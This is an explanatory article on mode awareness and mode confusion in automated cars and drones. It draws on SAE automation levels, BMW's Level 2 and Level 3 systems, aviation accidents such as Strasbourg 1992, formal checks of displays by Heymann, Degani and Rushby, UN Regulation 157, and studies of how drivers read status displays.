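# How mode indicators, handover requests and training help people understand autonomous vehicles and drones

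## What a user has to know about a machine that drives or flies itself

Automated vehicles and drones do some or all of the work of driving or flying, such as steering, holding speed or height, avoiding obstacles and choosing a path. Most still depend on a person at the wheel, at a hand-held controller or at a desk in a control centre. That person seldom knows how the software makes decisions and relies instead on a few conventions: a display that shows which mode is active, a signal to take control, and some training in what each mode does. Many people now rely on these conventions. In China, 70.5 percent of new passenger cars had combined steering and speed assistance as of July 2026, according to ministry figures in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026).

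### One trip, three arrangements

Suppose a commuter in Germany owns a BMW 7 Series from 2024 or 2025, which BMW Group's *Road to autonomous driving* describes as the first car approved for two different kinds of automation. She pulls out of her street driving by hand, so she steers, watches the road and must react to whatever happens on it.

On the motorway she switches on the Highway Assistant, which works at up to 130 km/h where a barrier or verge separates the two carriageways. The car steers and controls its speed and following distance, and she can take her hands off the wheel. She must still watch the road and react, whether to a lorry drifting out of its lane or to a mistake by the car, and she cannot count on a warning first. A camera checks that she is paying attention. When the system suggests overtaking, she confirms by looking at the exterior mirror, and the car changes lane.

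Then the traffic thickens and her speed drops below 60 km/h. A symbol behind the steering wheel shows that another function, Personal Pilot L3, is available, and she presses a button to start it. The car still steers, but now its sensors and software also monitor the road, and the car must respond to what happens there. She may answer emails or watch a video. Her only remaining duty is to take over within a few seconds of a takeover request (the machine's signal that a person must resume control). Roadworks ahead trigger a request, and she takes the wheel. If she had done nothing, the car would have braked to a controlled standstill, according to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*.

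On two stretches of this trip, the car steered itself while her hands were off the wheel. A passenger would have seen little difference between them, but she could safely read an email in the traffic jam, while reading it at 130 km/h might have killed someone. She knew when she could look away from the road because she understood a symbol on the display.

Electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported that BMW planned to drop Personal Pilot L3 from the 7 Series with the April 2026 facelift. The option cost €6,000, needed expensive laser sensors and worked only in slow motorway traffic. Mercedes-Benz had just paused its own equivalent, which ran at up to 95 km/h. Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) reported that by November BMW was citing weak demand but continuing development. Both German makers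 now sell assistance that does more of the driving but still requires the driver to watch. The supervised driving from the fast part of her trip is therefore spreading, while the Level 3 driving from the traffic jam has retreated in Germany for now.

### Modes, and losing track of them

Each arrangement on that trip is a *mode*, a state of the machine in which it does certain tasks itself and responds to inputs in a set way. For example, a look at the exterior mirror can start a lane change when the Highway Assistant is on, but does nothing in manual driving. *Mode awareness* means knowing which mode is active, what the machine does in it and what the person still has to do. *Mode confusion* means being wrong about which mode the machine is in or what it will do.

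Researchers developed these ideas further in aviation. Airline pilots first reported mode errors in the late 1980s, according to Sarter's *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*. Psychologists had already studied such errors with word processors and similar devices, where a user gives a command that suits one mode while the device is in another. A word processor changes mode only when its user tells it to, but Sarter and Woods (1993) pointed out in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* that cockpit automation can change mode without any new instruction, for example on reaching a programmed altitude or to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe state. A pilot can therefore go wrong just by failing to notice the change and step in. Sarter and Woods wanted a broader concept than mode error to cover this, so they defined mode awareness as a supervisor's ability to track and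 anticipate what the automation does.

Their account of a crash at Bangalore in 1990 shows how a pilot can change an aircraft's mode without noticing. The airliner had a mode called "open descent", in which the engines go to idle and the automation holds speed by pitching the nose, ignoring any altitude limits that the crew have programmed. One of the three ways to enter it was indirect, by selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off towards the previous target. The pilot did this, probably without realising that the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target, and so had no reason to expect a change of mode or to look for one on the display. The crew discovered the change ten seconds before impact and, with the engines at idle, could not recover.

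Sarter and Woods also put twenty airline pilots through a simulated flight that included several awkward events. During an aborted take-off, 65 percent of them did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling thrust, so they did not disconnect it. Some of these pilots described the settings correctly in the debriefing, which showed that they had the knowledge but had not used it in time. Only four of the twenty managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of those four said he had followed the standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing. Just five knew when to expect the indication that the go-around mode, which is used to abandon a landing, would be available.

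Twenty pilots on one simulator is a small sample, and the researchers chose events to expose gaps that routine flying may hide for years. Still, these were professionals trained on the equipment, and most drivers get no comparable training. However, a car has far fewer modes than the cockpit in the study, which gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude.

Sarter and Woods traced the trouble to faulty mental models of the automation and to displays that left pilots to work out its behaviour from scattered indications. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, another NASA paper, divides it into misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how the machine behaves in that mode, and having difficulty predicting its behaviour. Research on cars sometimes uses a narrower definition. In *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation*, Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and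 colleagues (2021) describe mode awareness as the driver's awareness of the vehicle's current automation mode. By that definition, a driver who can read the word "assist" on the dashboard already has it. The cockpit work suggests that understanding and predicting what the machine will do in that mode is harder than reading the label.

### Who does what at Levels 2, 3 and 4

The car industry describes how driving duties are divided between person and machine with a scale from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. The scale comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. Three of the levels matter most for people who share the driving with a machine.

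| | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Reacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, driver assistance | Car | Driver | Driver, at all times, with or without a warning |
| Level 3, conditional automation | Car | Car | Car, until a takeover request; then the person |
| Level 4, high automation | Car | Car | Car, which must reach a safe state without human help |

SAE calls Level 2 "partial driving automation", though "driver assistance" is the more common term outside the standard. The Highway Assistant is a Level 2 system, and Personal Pilot L3 is a Level 3 system. The usual example of Level 4 is a robotaxi that carries passengers with nobody at the wheel.

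The border between Levels 3 and 4 causes the most misunderstanding, because the BMW, at Level 3, can also stop by itself. SAE tried to clear this up in its 2021 revision, which allowed for some automatic fallback at Level 3 and some alerts to people inside the vehicle at Level 4, as ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International noted. A Level 3 system is designed to rely on a person who is ready to respond, and its automatic stop is a backup in case that person doesn't. A Level 4 system has to cope even if everyone on board is asleep.

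An SAE level applies to whichever function is engaged at that moment, so calling a car "Level 3" is imprecise. The commuter's BMW ran at Levels 0, 2 and 3 within an hour. The level describes the role that the design expects of a person, even if the person neglects it. A driver who stops watching the road under cruise control is still the driver. The scale is therefore useful for assigning duties, but it isn't evidence that people can perform those duties or even know what they are. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the scale and found a gap between the clarity it provides and what these groups understand. They add that there is no obviously better replacement.

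Every level short of 5 also has *operating conditions* ("operational design domain" in the standards), the limits of road, speed, weather and so on within which a mode is designed to work. For example, the automated mode of a Level 3 saloon from the Chinese brand Arcfox works on highways and urban expressways, in a single lane, at no more than 80 km/h, and only on designated expressways in Beijing, according to China Daily's *China grants first ever L3 autonomous driving approvals*. Thirty of these cars began running there in January 2026 and had covered more than 150,000 kilometres by mid-October, Xinhua reports. Someone in the driving seat can check the speed limit against the speedometer, but they depend on the car's display to know whether the expressway is designated, because they cannot tell from the road itself.

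### The same structure in the air

SAE's levels cover only road vehicles, but drone pilots face the same kind of problem. A typical small drone with four rotors has a manual mode, in which the sticks tilt the aircraft directly. If the pilot lets go, it levels out but keeps drifting with the wind. In position-hold mode, the drone uses satellite positioning and other sensors to stay over one spot. The sticks move it away from that spot, and if the pilot lets go, it stops and hovers. In mission mode, it follows a stored route while the pilot supervises. In return-home mode, it typically climbs to a preset height, flies back to its takeoff point and lands.

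So who steers, who watches and who must react depends on the mode. Releasing a stick, probably the most instinctive thing a worried pilot does, stops the aircraft in one mode and lets it drift in another. Many drones also enter return-home mode without a command when the battery runs low or the radio link fails, and uncommanded mode changes like this have troubled airline pilots. If it happens while a pilot is inspecting the underside of a bridge, the aircraft will climb, as designed, and hit the bridge deck unless it can detect it.

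### Three kinds of knowledge

If the commuter's car brakes hard on a clear motorway with the Highway Assistant on, she might want to know which mode is active, what the car will do next, and why its software braked.

The display settles which mode is active, provided that she looks at it and understands the label.

Manuals and displays can only partly tell a driver what the car will do next. They can convey the behaviour that follows rules engineers wrote down: the system works up to a certain speed, changes lane only after the driver confirms, and issues a takeover request at roadworks. Displays can also show the machine's intentions. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) recommends that displays relate present information to past values and future expectations, advice drawn from a review of 120 articles and revised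 after practitioners had tried it out. Engineers can formally test whether a display carries enough information to predict the next change of mode. But no symbol will tell the driver whether the software is about to mistake the next shadow for an obstacle, since that depends on how the software interprets a scene nobody has shown it before.

The reason for the braking may lie deeper, in the software that identifies objects from camera and sensor signals. In many automated vehicles, this software has learned from large amounts of driving data, and no engineer wrote the rule that made it classify this particular pattern of light as an obstacle. *Model-level interpretability* is the attempt to explain such decisions from the inner workings of the learned software. Unlike interface design, it mostly serves engineers and investigators, who can spend hours or months studying a decision that the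 driver had only a second or two to react to.

Older aviation research can blur this distinction. Sarter and Woods quote Earl Wiener, a researcher on cockpit automation, who said that pilots most often ask what the automation is doing now, why, and what it will do next. The "why" was in a sense a request to explain the software, but the mode changes that confused those pilots followed rules that people had written. "You selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off" fully explains why the Bangalore airliner changed mode, and a display could have shown that. For a learned system, an answer of this kind explains the mode logic around the software but not how the software makes its decisions.

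In practice, being able to predict a machine is also different from being able to explain it. A driver may know from experience that her car brakes under a particular bridge every morning, and keep a foot ready, without knowing why it brakes. An engineer may be able to reconstruct exactly why a network misread one scene but not know which scene it will misread next. The driver's knowledge is more useful for getting home safely, at least on that road.

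Regulators have so far asked for knowledge that a user can act on. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems in June 2026. The rules require clear guidance for users on how a system works, its limitations and how to operate it, according to *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs. China's mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4, in force from July 2027, requires Level 3 cars to be able to monitor whether the driver is ready to take over.

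This works well as long as the machine detects when it has reached its limits, or the person can see the error and has time to correct it. Silent failures are the hard case, because the machine does not detect its error, so its displays stay normal and it issues no takeover request. At Level 2 the driver is supposed to catch the error, but her display shows the correct mode and no sign of trouble. At Level 3 she may be reading, which leaves only the software that made the error to monitor the driving. When is it enough to know the mode and what the machine will probably do next, and when does somebody also need to know why its software decides as it does?

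## How mode confusion arises and how a display can be checked for it

Engineers usually write the rules for changing mode themselves, even in a car whose perception software learned from driving data. For example, one rule might start automated steering when the driver presses a button, and another might end it when she brakes. Engineers can draw these rules as a diagram, with a circle for each state of the machine and an arrow for each event that moves it to another state. Computer scientists call this a *finite state machine*. The driver has a simpler mental diagram, pieced together from the manual, the display and experience. Where the two diagrams differ on what comes next, the car can enter a mode she did not expect. Engineers can search for these differences before anyone drives the car.

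### Running the machine and the user's model side by side

No interface shows everything that happens inside a machine, and one that did would overwhelm the user with detail, so designers have to find out whether the details they leave out matter. Heymann and Degani's *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces* sets out a method for checking this, which needs four descriptions. The first covers the machine, with all its states and transitions. The second covers the user's task, which determines which states the user has to tell apart. A typical task is to know which mode the machine is in and which mode it will enter next. The third covers the interface, which consists of the controls and the display. The fourth is the *user model*, which is what the manual and training teach about the machine's behaviour.

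To check a display, the analyst starts the machine and the user model together, feeds both the same events in every possible order, and compares them after each event. This can reveal three kinds of fault. In an *error state*, the user is wrong about which mode the machine is in. In a *restricting state* (called a "blocking" state in Heymann and Degani's report), the machine can make a change that the user does not know about, for instance if a car leaves its automated mode at the end of the motorway and the manual never mentions it. In an *augmenting state*, the user expects a change that is unavailable, for instance if they press a button to start a mode and nothing happens.

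Heymann and Degani illustrate the method with a vehicle transmission that has three gears, low, medium and high, which the driver changes with a lever. Within each gear, the transmission shifts automatically among internal torque settings that the driver never sees. In low gear, pushing the lever up leads to medium from two of the three internal settings and to high from the third. A display that reads LOW is accurate, but the driver cannot tell from it which gear the next push will select. They then consider a display with two labels for low gear, meant to show her which gear comes next.

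### A worked example

The same fault is easy to build into a car. A car might have two automated modes, Assist at Level 2 and Auto at Level 3. Auto has two internal versions, which share one icon on the display. In one version, the cameras pick up the lane markings clearly. In the other, the markings have faded and the car relies on its map and the vehicle ahead.

| State of the car | Icon | If the driver brakes | If she presses the button | If the lane data change |
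|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | OFF | stays Off | Assist | no effect |
| Assist | ASSIST | Off | Auto, good lane data | no effect |
| Auto, good lane data | AUTO | Assist | Off | Auto, poor lane data |
| Auto, poor lane data | AUTO | Off | Off | Auto, good lane data |

The engineers had a sensible reason to give braking two different results. Assist needs lane markings to steer by, so the car drops back to Assist only when it has them. The manual omits this condition and states that braking in Auto always leads to Assist. The following example compares the car with the driver's model of it during one drive.

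| Event | State of the car | What the driver expects |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Off | Off |
| She presses the button | Assist | Assist |
| She presses the button | Auto, good lane data | Auto |
| The lane markings fade | Auto, poor lane data | Auto |
| She brakes | Off | Assist |
| She presses the button | Assist | Auto |

The two columns match until she brakes, which produces an error state. The display now reads OFF, so a glance would show her the mistake, but she has just braked for something and is probably looking at the road. If she lifts her foot and waits for the car to steer, it will drift out of its lane. It is even more dangerous if she presses the button to get Auto back. One press would select Auto from Assist, but because the car is in Off it selects Assist, and she may pick up her phone in a mode that requires her to watch the road.

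A better manual would not solve the problem. It could explain that braking leads to Assist when the lane data are good and to Off when they are poor, which is true, but the driver could not use this information because the icon is the same in both cases. Heymann and Degani's condition for an adequate display makes the reason precise. Let *s* be the full sequence of events in the machine, and let Π(*s*) be what the user can observe of it, which leaves out the hidden events. If two sequences look the same to the user, so that Π(*s*₁) = Π(*s*₂), they must leave the machine in states that she does not have to tell apart. The car breaks this condition:

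- *s*₁ = press, press, brake. The car ends in Assist.
- *s*₂ = press, press, markings fade, brake. The car ends in Off.

Without the hidden event, both sequences are "press, press, brake". The driver has done the same things and seen the same icons up to the moment she braked, but the car ends in a different mode in each sequence, and the two modes require her to do different things.

One repair is to give Auto with poor lane data its own icon. The driver can then tell from the display when the markings fade, *s*₁ and *s*₂ no longer look alike, and with a corrected manual she can predict both results. But she has one more icon to learn and keep checking, and it may change just as she moves her foot to the brake.

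Alternatively, the engineers can make braking switch both versions of Auto to Off. The two versions then respond identically to everything the driver does, so they can share an icon and the lane data can stay hidden. But a driver who brakes on a well-marked road then loses Assist and has to steer at once. UN rules may also limit the choice, because they restrict which assistance can follow when a driver deactivates an automated mode.

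The change to the machine is probably safer for someone who seldom studies the display, since she has one rule to remember and nothing to look up. Heymann and Degani's procedure would not lead to that change, because they take the machine as given and look for the smallest interface that is still correct for it, which here means the extra icon. A carmaker that runs the check only after settling the mode logic will tend to add icons even where it could have removed a distinction from the logic.

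### Letting a computer search

An engineer can check four states by hand. Larger systems are harder to check because failures can come from unexpected interactions among their parts, including the human operator (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*). In *model checking*, a program explores every state that a system can reach and, if it finds a forbidden one, prints the steps that led there. Engineers have long used it on computer hardware and communication protocols. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) described an autopilot and a pilot's expectations as two state machines running in parallel and applied model checking to them.

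His test case came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 airliner simulators. The autopilot had one setting for how the aircraft climbed, for example at a fixed vertical speed, and another, called altitude capture, that made it level off at a chosen height. One captain had armed altitude capture for 5,000 feet. Near that height, the autopilot automatically entered a levelling-off mode, which disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the wheel that sets vertical speed. This took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode, and with altitude capture disarmed, it would no longer stop the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," he said as the aircraft passed the assigned height at about 4,000 feet a minute. He levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

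The only sign that the autopilot had become vulnerable in this way was a label disappearing from one small window. The captain had a tenth of a second to notice, which is too short for any display to help.

Rushby needed very little to reproduce the problem. He described the autopilot with two variables: the climb mode, which had four possible values, and whether altitude capture was armed. A third variable stood for the pilot's belief that the aircraft would level off. He assumed that a pilot would expect altitude capture, once armed, to stay on until the aircraft reached the chosen height, unless the pilot cancelled it. The program then had to confirm that one condition held in every reachable state:

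pilot expects levelling off = (altitude capture is armed) or (autopilot is levelling off)

It found a violation in 0.24 seconds on a computer of the time. The violation followed the same steps the captain had taken: arming altitude capture, approaching the altitude, and then selecting vertical speed.

Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found this flaw by examining a formal description of the autopilot by hand, and had proposed a repair in which altitude capture stayed armed until the aircraft was level at the chosen height. When Rushby put the repair into his model, the program found a new surprise, in which a pilot who pressed the altitude-hold button while climbing would cancel altitude capture without expecting to. He undid that part of the change, and the program found a different surprise. A pilot who pressed the capture button again during levelling off would expect to cancel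 the capture, but the aircraft would level off anyway. The program stopped finding surprises only after he made the autopilot ignore the capture button during that phase. This is perhaps the best argument for checking by machine, since two experts had studied a tiny system closely and their repair could still surprise a pilot.

Rushby meant this as a demonstration, and he did not know whether his model matched the real autopilot in every detail. The versions of his model had between 7 and 14 reachable states, while programs that check such models routinely handle tens of millions. A plausible expectation, taken from training material for example, is enough to expose a design that would mislead anyone who held it, so he did not need to know what any actual pilot was thinking.

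He also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could flip the pilot's belief at any moment. The program reported many errors. He then added a cockpit light that shows when altitude capture is armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. After that, the search found no action whose result would surprise the pilot.

### The Air Inter accident

Real pilots do not always check the light. On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 was approaching Strasbourg with 96 people on board. The captain had planned to use the instrument landing system for one runway direction, but accepted a different approach when the controller warned of a delay. The airline rarely flew this type of approach. The captain calculated that it required a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The aircraft started down in the right place but descended at 3,300 feet per minute, about four times the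 proper rate. Roughly a minute later it hit a mountain, killing 87 people.

The autopilot could take a descent command as an angle or as a vertical speed. Pilots pressed a button to choose between the two, then set either value with the same knob and read it in the same window. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3". A vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33", because the window left off the last two zeros. The display showed the mode in letters a third the size of the digits. Another button right beside the knob looked exactly like the mode button but switched the altitude reading to metres.

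The investigators were less certain than many later accounts that the crash resulted from a mode error. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) could not establish any scenario with certainty, but rated two "quite probable". In one, the captain thought the autopilot was in angle mode, either because he forgot to press the mode button or because he pressed the metres button by mistake. In the other, he knew it was in vertical-speed mode but dialled "33" mechanically, because he had announced the figure 3.3 in his briefing. Only the first scenario involves confusion about the mode. The commission rated a technical fault "not very probable" but could not exclude one, because eight months later a control panel on another aircraft was found to corrupt the value that pilots had dialled. It was the only such unit found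 in 1.4 million flying hours.

The commission's *Recommendations relating to the ergonomics of the aircraft-crew interface* described confusion between the two modes as probable. *Airbus A320-111*, a later summary by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, calls it "highly probable", which goes beyond what the investigators concluded. The investigators did have other reasons to take mode confusion seriously. They learned of at least two earlier incidents, in different countries, that closely resembled this scenario, and reports of them had never reached the manufacturer or the certification authorities. One airline had forbidden its crews to use the angle mode because it did not want to pay for the extra training. By 20 February 1992, a month after the crash, the French aviation authority had warned operators about confusing the modes, according to the commission's *Recommendations concerning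 the crew*.

Heymann and Degani's check would probably not have caught the problem beforehand if the analyst had asked only whether the pilots could work out the mode, because the cockpit showed it on both the control panel and each pilot's main flight display. Heymann and Degani deliberately consider what information a user gets and when, but not how it looks. The mode display's appearance may have mattered a good deal at Strasbourg. The commission calculated that a pilot could read the mode label on the main display only while looking within about two degrees of it, and both men were absorbed in lining up with the runway after a turn that was too tight. The vertical-speed indicator had been amber for about 40 seconds when they hit the mountain. The captain noticed the airspeed rising and extended the airbrakes, but apparently did not ask himself why it was rising.

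The check might have exposed that the pilots' main displays did not show the autopilot's target descent value, although training taught crews to confirm every selection there. The commission recommended adding the value and replacing the shortened figures with unambiguous ones. Later versions of the control panel show "-3300", according to the FAA. This change helps whichever explanation is right, because four digits look wrong both to a pilot who expects an angle and to one who has dialled the wrong number.

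How much the design was to blame is still hard to say. Both pilots were new to the A320, the captain with 162 hours on it and the co-pilot with 61. The Commission of Investigation could not demonstrate a direct causal link between the layout and the accident, but in its recommendations it counted parts of the design as a contributory factor. Flight International reported that a court later acquitted Bernard Ziegler, Airbus's former chief engineer, of charges relating to the design. Air Inter had also chosen not to fit a ground proximity warning system, because early versions gave too many false alarms. Such a system reacts to the terrain, so it can warn a crew whatever mode they believe the aircraft is in.

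### Where the method stops

The worked example and the MD-88 case both show that people can predict mode changes without understanding the underlying software. To predict what braking would do, the driver of the invented car needed to know only whether the lane-detection software currently rated the lane data as good or poor, not how it reached that rating. For this kind of confusion, a clearer display or a simpler rule helps more than an explanation of the software, and engineers can verify that the fix works before the car goes on sale.

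That result depends on a complete list of states. The table for the invented car assumes that pressing the button in Assist always starts Auto with good lane data. Suppose the driver presses it on a road with worn markings and Auto does not start. She expected Auto, so this is an augmenting state, but no search of the four-state model can find it because the model leaves out "Assist with poor lane data". Engineers who think of it can add the state and a symbol that shows when Auto is available, like the one behind the steering wheel of the commuter's BMW. This omission is easy to spot, but a real car's mode logic has far more places where engineers could miss a state.

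Rushby's model also left out time, speeds, heights and everything the aircraft did within a mode, because it covered only the changes between modes. He acknowledged that his approach could not detect problems caused by overloaded attention or difficulty recalling the right mental model. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, later combined the exhaustive search with simulations that include continuous time. A simulation can represent how long a pilot has to react, but it follows one course of events at a time, while the exhaustive search covers every course of events its model allows.

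The check can miss errors made by learned perception, and adding states to the model of the car does not fix this. Suppose the invented car is in Auto and its software mistakes a seam of tar for the lane marking, so the car follows the seam towards the barrier. The software rates the lane data as good, the icon correctly reads AUTO, and braking would switch the car to Assist, as described in the manual. Every transition agrees with the driver's model, so the check finds nothing wrong. An engineer could add a state called "Auto, following the wrong line", but no icon could show that the car had entered it, because this is a silent failure, which the software does not detect.

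## Status displays inside the car

Researchers have to test displays with drivers to learn whether they notice them, whether they read the icons as the designers intended, and what they do in response, because a formal check cannot establish these things. The experiments support a few design features, but they also suggest that some mode confusion comes from beliefs about automation that drivers hold before they look at the display.

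### What the driver needs to see

A driver needs to see which mode is active, what she must still do in that mode, whether another mode is available, and when any of this is about to change.

Carmakers can signal the car's status in several ways, each with a weakness. An icon is compact, but drivers have to learn what it means. Text is explicit, but drivers have to look straight at it. A driver watching the road or a film can notice a strip of light in the steering wheel or below the windscreen out of the corner of her eye, but the strip can convey little more than a colour and a change. She can hear a sound wherever she is looking, but it doesn't last, so it suits a change of mode better than a lasting state. Vibration works only through something she is touching, such as the seat or the wheel.

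In *Development and evaluation of a human machine interface to support mode awareness*, Tinga, van Zeumeren and colleagues (2023) set out requirements for the interface of a car with four modes: manual driving, assistance that the driver must supervise, a Level 3 mode, and a Level 4 mode in which the driver could sleep. They based these on a literature review and five small studies with 146 people in total. They concluded that the display must always show the current mode and how much time is left in it, in a way that is easy to understand and doesn't overload the driver. When a change is near, the display should also show the next mode. They advise against telling the driver too directly what she may do, for example that she can now work on a laptop, and prefer to nudge her towards a suitable choice.

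### What the UN rules require

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets legal requirements for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited. Paragraph 6.4.2 specifies what the driver must see and hear.

| Moment | Required signal |
|---|---|
| The driver tries to start the system, but it is unavailable | At least a visual message |
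| The system is active | A steering wheel or vehicle with "A" or "AUTO", or a standardised symbol; also an easily noticed indication in her peripheral vision, near her line of sight to the road. Both stay constant in regular operation |
| A takeover request starts | A change in at least the peripheral indication, for example to another colour or to slow flashing |
| The system switches off | The active signal or the takeover instruction disappears. A sound accompanies this, unless a takeover request with a sound came first |

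In the active state, a symbol identifies the mode for a driver who looks at it, and a peripheral indication lets her notice a change when she is looking elsewhere. The regulation's examples of a peripheral indication are a prominent area of the instrument cluster and a light along part of the steering wheel's rim. Manufacturers may use other designs if they can show that drivers will perceive them equally well, so the displays in two approved cars can look quite different.

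The sound at deactivation matters because the visual notice can be just a symbol going out, like the label the MD-88 captain missed. The rule requires the sound when the automation stops without an audible takeover request.

These display rules do not require the car to show that Level 3 is available before the driver tries to start it, how long it is likely to last, or what the driver may do during that time. They call for an "unambiguous" signal but do not specify how much it must differ from the driver assistance symbol in the same car, even though confusing those two would be the most dangerous mix-up.

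This version took effect in January 2023. Regulation 157 was on a list of rules that the UN forum might amend in June 2026, according to the Council of the EU. The forum adopted the broader regulation on automated driving that month, UN News reported, but it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months.

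### Off, standby and available

If the display shows nothing about the automated mode, the driver may have switched the system off, or it may be running in the background, ready to offer to drive once the road is suitable. On 10 February 2026, China proposed a way to distinguish these two states, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, a log of UN documents on vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* summarises the proposal, under which a system that is "off" cannot perform any activity, while one that is "on" is either driving or on standby. The change would bring the terminology into line with the UN's existing rules for driver assistance.

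A related proposal would add an "available" state within standby. According to GlobalAutoRegs, no automated feature is driving in this state, but the system may be doing other work, such as checking whether the car is within its operating conditions. This is an odd use of the word, because a driver would probably take "available" to mean that the mode will start if she presses the button, which is not guaranteed while the system is still checking.

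Heymann and Degani's test helps decide which of these states a driver needs to see. She has to be able to tell two states apart if pressing the button starts automated driving in one and does nothing in the other. Whether the system is off or waiting for a suitable road matters less at that moment, but it determines whether she can expect an offer of automated driving later in the trip. Both proposals concern a draft guidance document for the new regulation. The UN forum could adopt the document in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

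### What drivers understand from a picture

The largest of the experiments tested Level 2 displays, which Regulation 157 does not cover. Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers’ understanding*, collected 23 displays from twenty car brands and reduced them to interchangeable parts. The parts included three ways to picture the car ahead, five ways to picture the lane or the steering, and three options for reminding the driver to hold the wheel: an icon of hands on a wheel with the words "Keep hands on steering wheel", the icon alone, or no reminder. These parts combine into 45 displays. In an online questionnaire, 1,080 people who had driven with Level 2 systems each saw one randomly chosen display and answered questions about it.

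The way the display showed the lane or the car ahead did not significantly affect what people understood. With every version, they disagreed widely about what the car and the driver were each doing. Around 16 percent thought the car was fully in charge of steering, and more than 18 percent thought the driver was. For speed and distance, over 30 percent thought the car was fully in charge and over 8 percent thought the driver was, while the rest thought that one of them did part of the work or that they shared it.

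Without the reminder, 82.5 percent of people knew that they had to keep their hands on the wheel most of the time, compared with 87.8 percent of those who saw the icon and about 94 percent of those who saw the icon and text. The text also led more people to believe that the driver did all the steering. This is wrong for a car that assists with steering, but it is a much safer mistake than believing that the car does all the steering.

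These percentages probably overstate how well the displays work. Just before the questions, everyone had read that a Level 2 car controls speed and distance and assists with steering, and that the driver must keep her hands on the wheel. Nearly one in five of those who saw no reminder still did not give the right answer. The answers about speed are also hard to interpret, since people who said that the car fully controlled speed may have been repeating what they had read.

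All 45 displays in the study also had the same two small icons, for cruise control and lane keeping. The study therefore did not test how people would do without the icons, but it shows that redrawing the large picture in the middle, which many carmakers have put effort into, achieves little. A line of plain text seems to help drivers understand their duty more than the picture does, but current cars often show that text only as a pop-up after the driver has let go of the wheel.

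### Sixteen drivers on a real road

The survey used still pictures on a computer instead of real driving, and it covered only one level of automation. In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) observed people switching between manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3 in traffic. They used a *Wizard-of-Oz* set-up, in which a hidden person simulates a system that does not yet exist. Sixteen drivers each spent about 45 minutes at the wheel of a modified Volvo on a city highway in Gothenburg, Sweden. Level 2 was Volvo's own assistance system. In Level 3, a driver hidden in the back seat drove the car while a second person operated the display.

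All sixteen drivers regularly used adaptive cruise control, and the researchers explained both automated modes to them before they set off. Each driver used two displays, switching halfway through. Display A was deliberately sparse, and Display B was a redesign intended to make the driver's responsibilities more explicit. Cameras recorded what the drivers did, and the drivers commented aloud as they drove.

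| Observed error | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Switching Level 2 off by accident | 4 | 2 |
| Trying to start Level 3 where it was unavailable | 16 | 3 |
| Taking hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Keeping hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Confusion about the mode after a takeover request | 0 | 3 |

The most worrying of these errors is letting go of the wheel in Level 2, which five of the sixteen drivers did. It happened less often with display A, which had a large central picture of a hand on the wheel, than with display B, which had a small icon. This fits the survey's finding about reminders, though with so few drivers, one person's habit could account for the difference.

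Kim and colleagues thought trial-and-error learning was a more likely explanation than display B for the gap of 16 to 3 in attempts to start Level 3. Both displays announced in text when Level 3 was available, and neither showed anything about it during ordinary Level 2 driving. When pressing the buttons had no effect, the car gave no reason, so some drivers tried again. Regulation 157 would have required a message that the system was unavailable, but not a reason. "Not available on this road" would take little more space than "not available" and might have stopped the guessing.

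Drivers who switched Level 2 off by accident, usually by touching a pedal, eventually noticed but did not understand why it had happened. Adding a sound may not solve this. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier road study by Wilson and colleagues (2020) in which drivers missed an unintended deactivation even though the car gave both a visual and an audible signal. They often discovered the mode from the car's behaviour instead, for example when it failed to slow down as expected.

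Three drivers were unsure which mode they were in after their first takeover request. Two of them had expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had been using before Level 3, but it went to manual driving. Regulation 157 requires the same behaviour: when a Level 3 system switches off, the car may not automatically start another function that continuously steers or controls speed. The invented car whose Auto mode dropped back to Assist would break this rule. Drivers can therefore learn to expect manual driving after every takeover.

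In December 2025 Germany and the United Kingdom proposed letting automated driving fall back to assisted driving under the new rules, GlobalAutoRegs records. A UN working group has put such transitions on its list for future work, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*. Such a fallback would spare drivers an abrupt return to steering by hand, but the display would have to show them within seconds how much of the driving they had just taken back.

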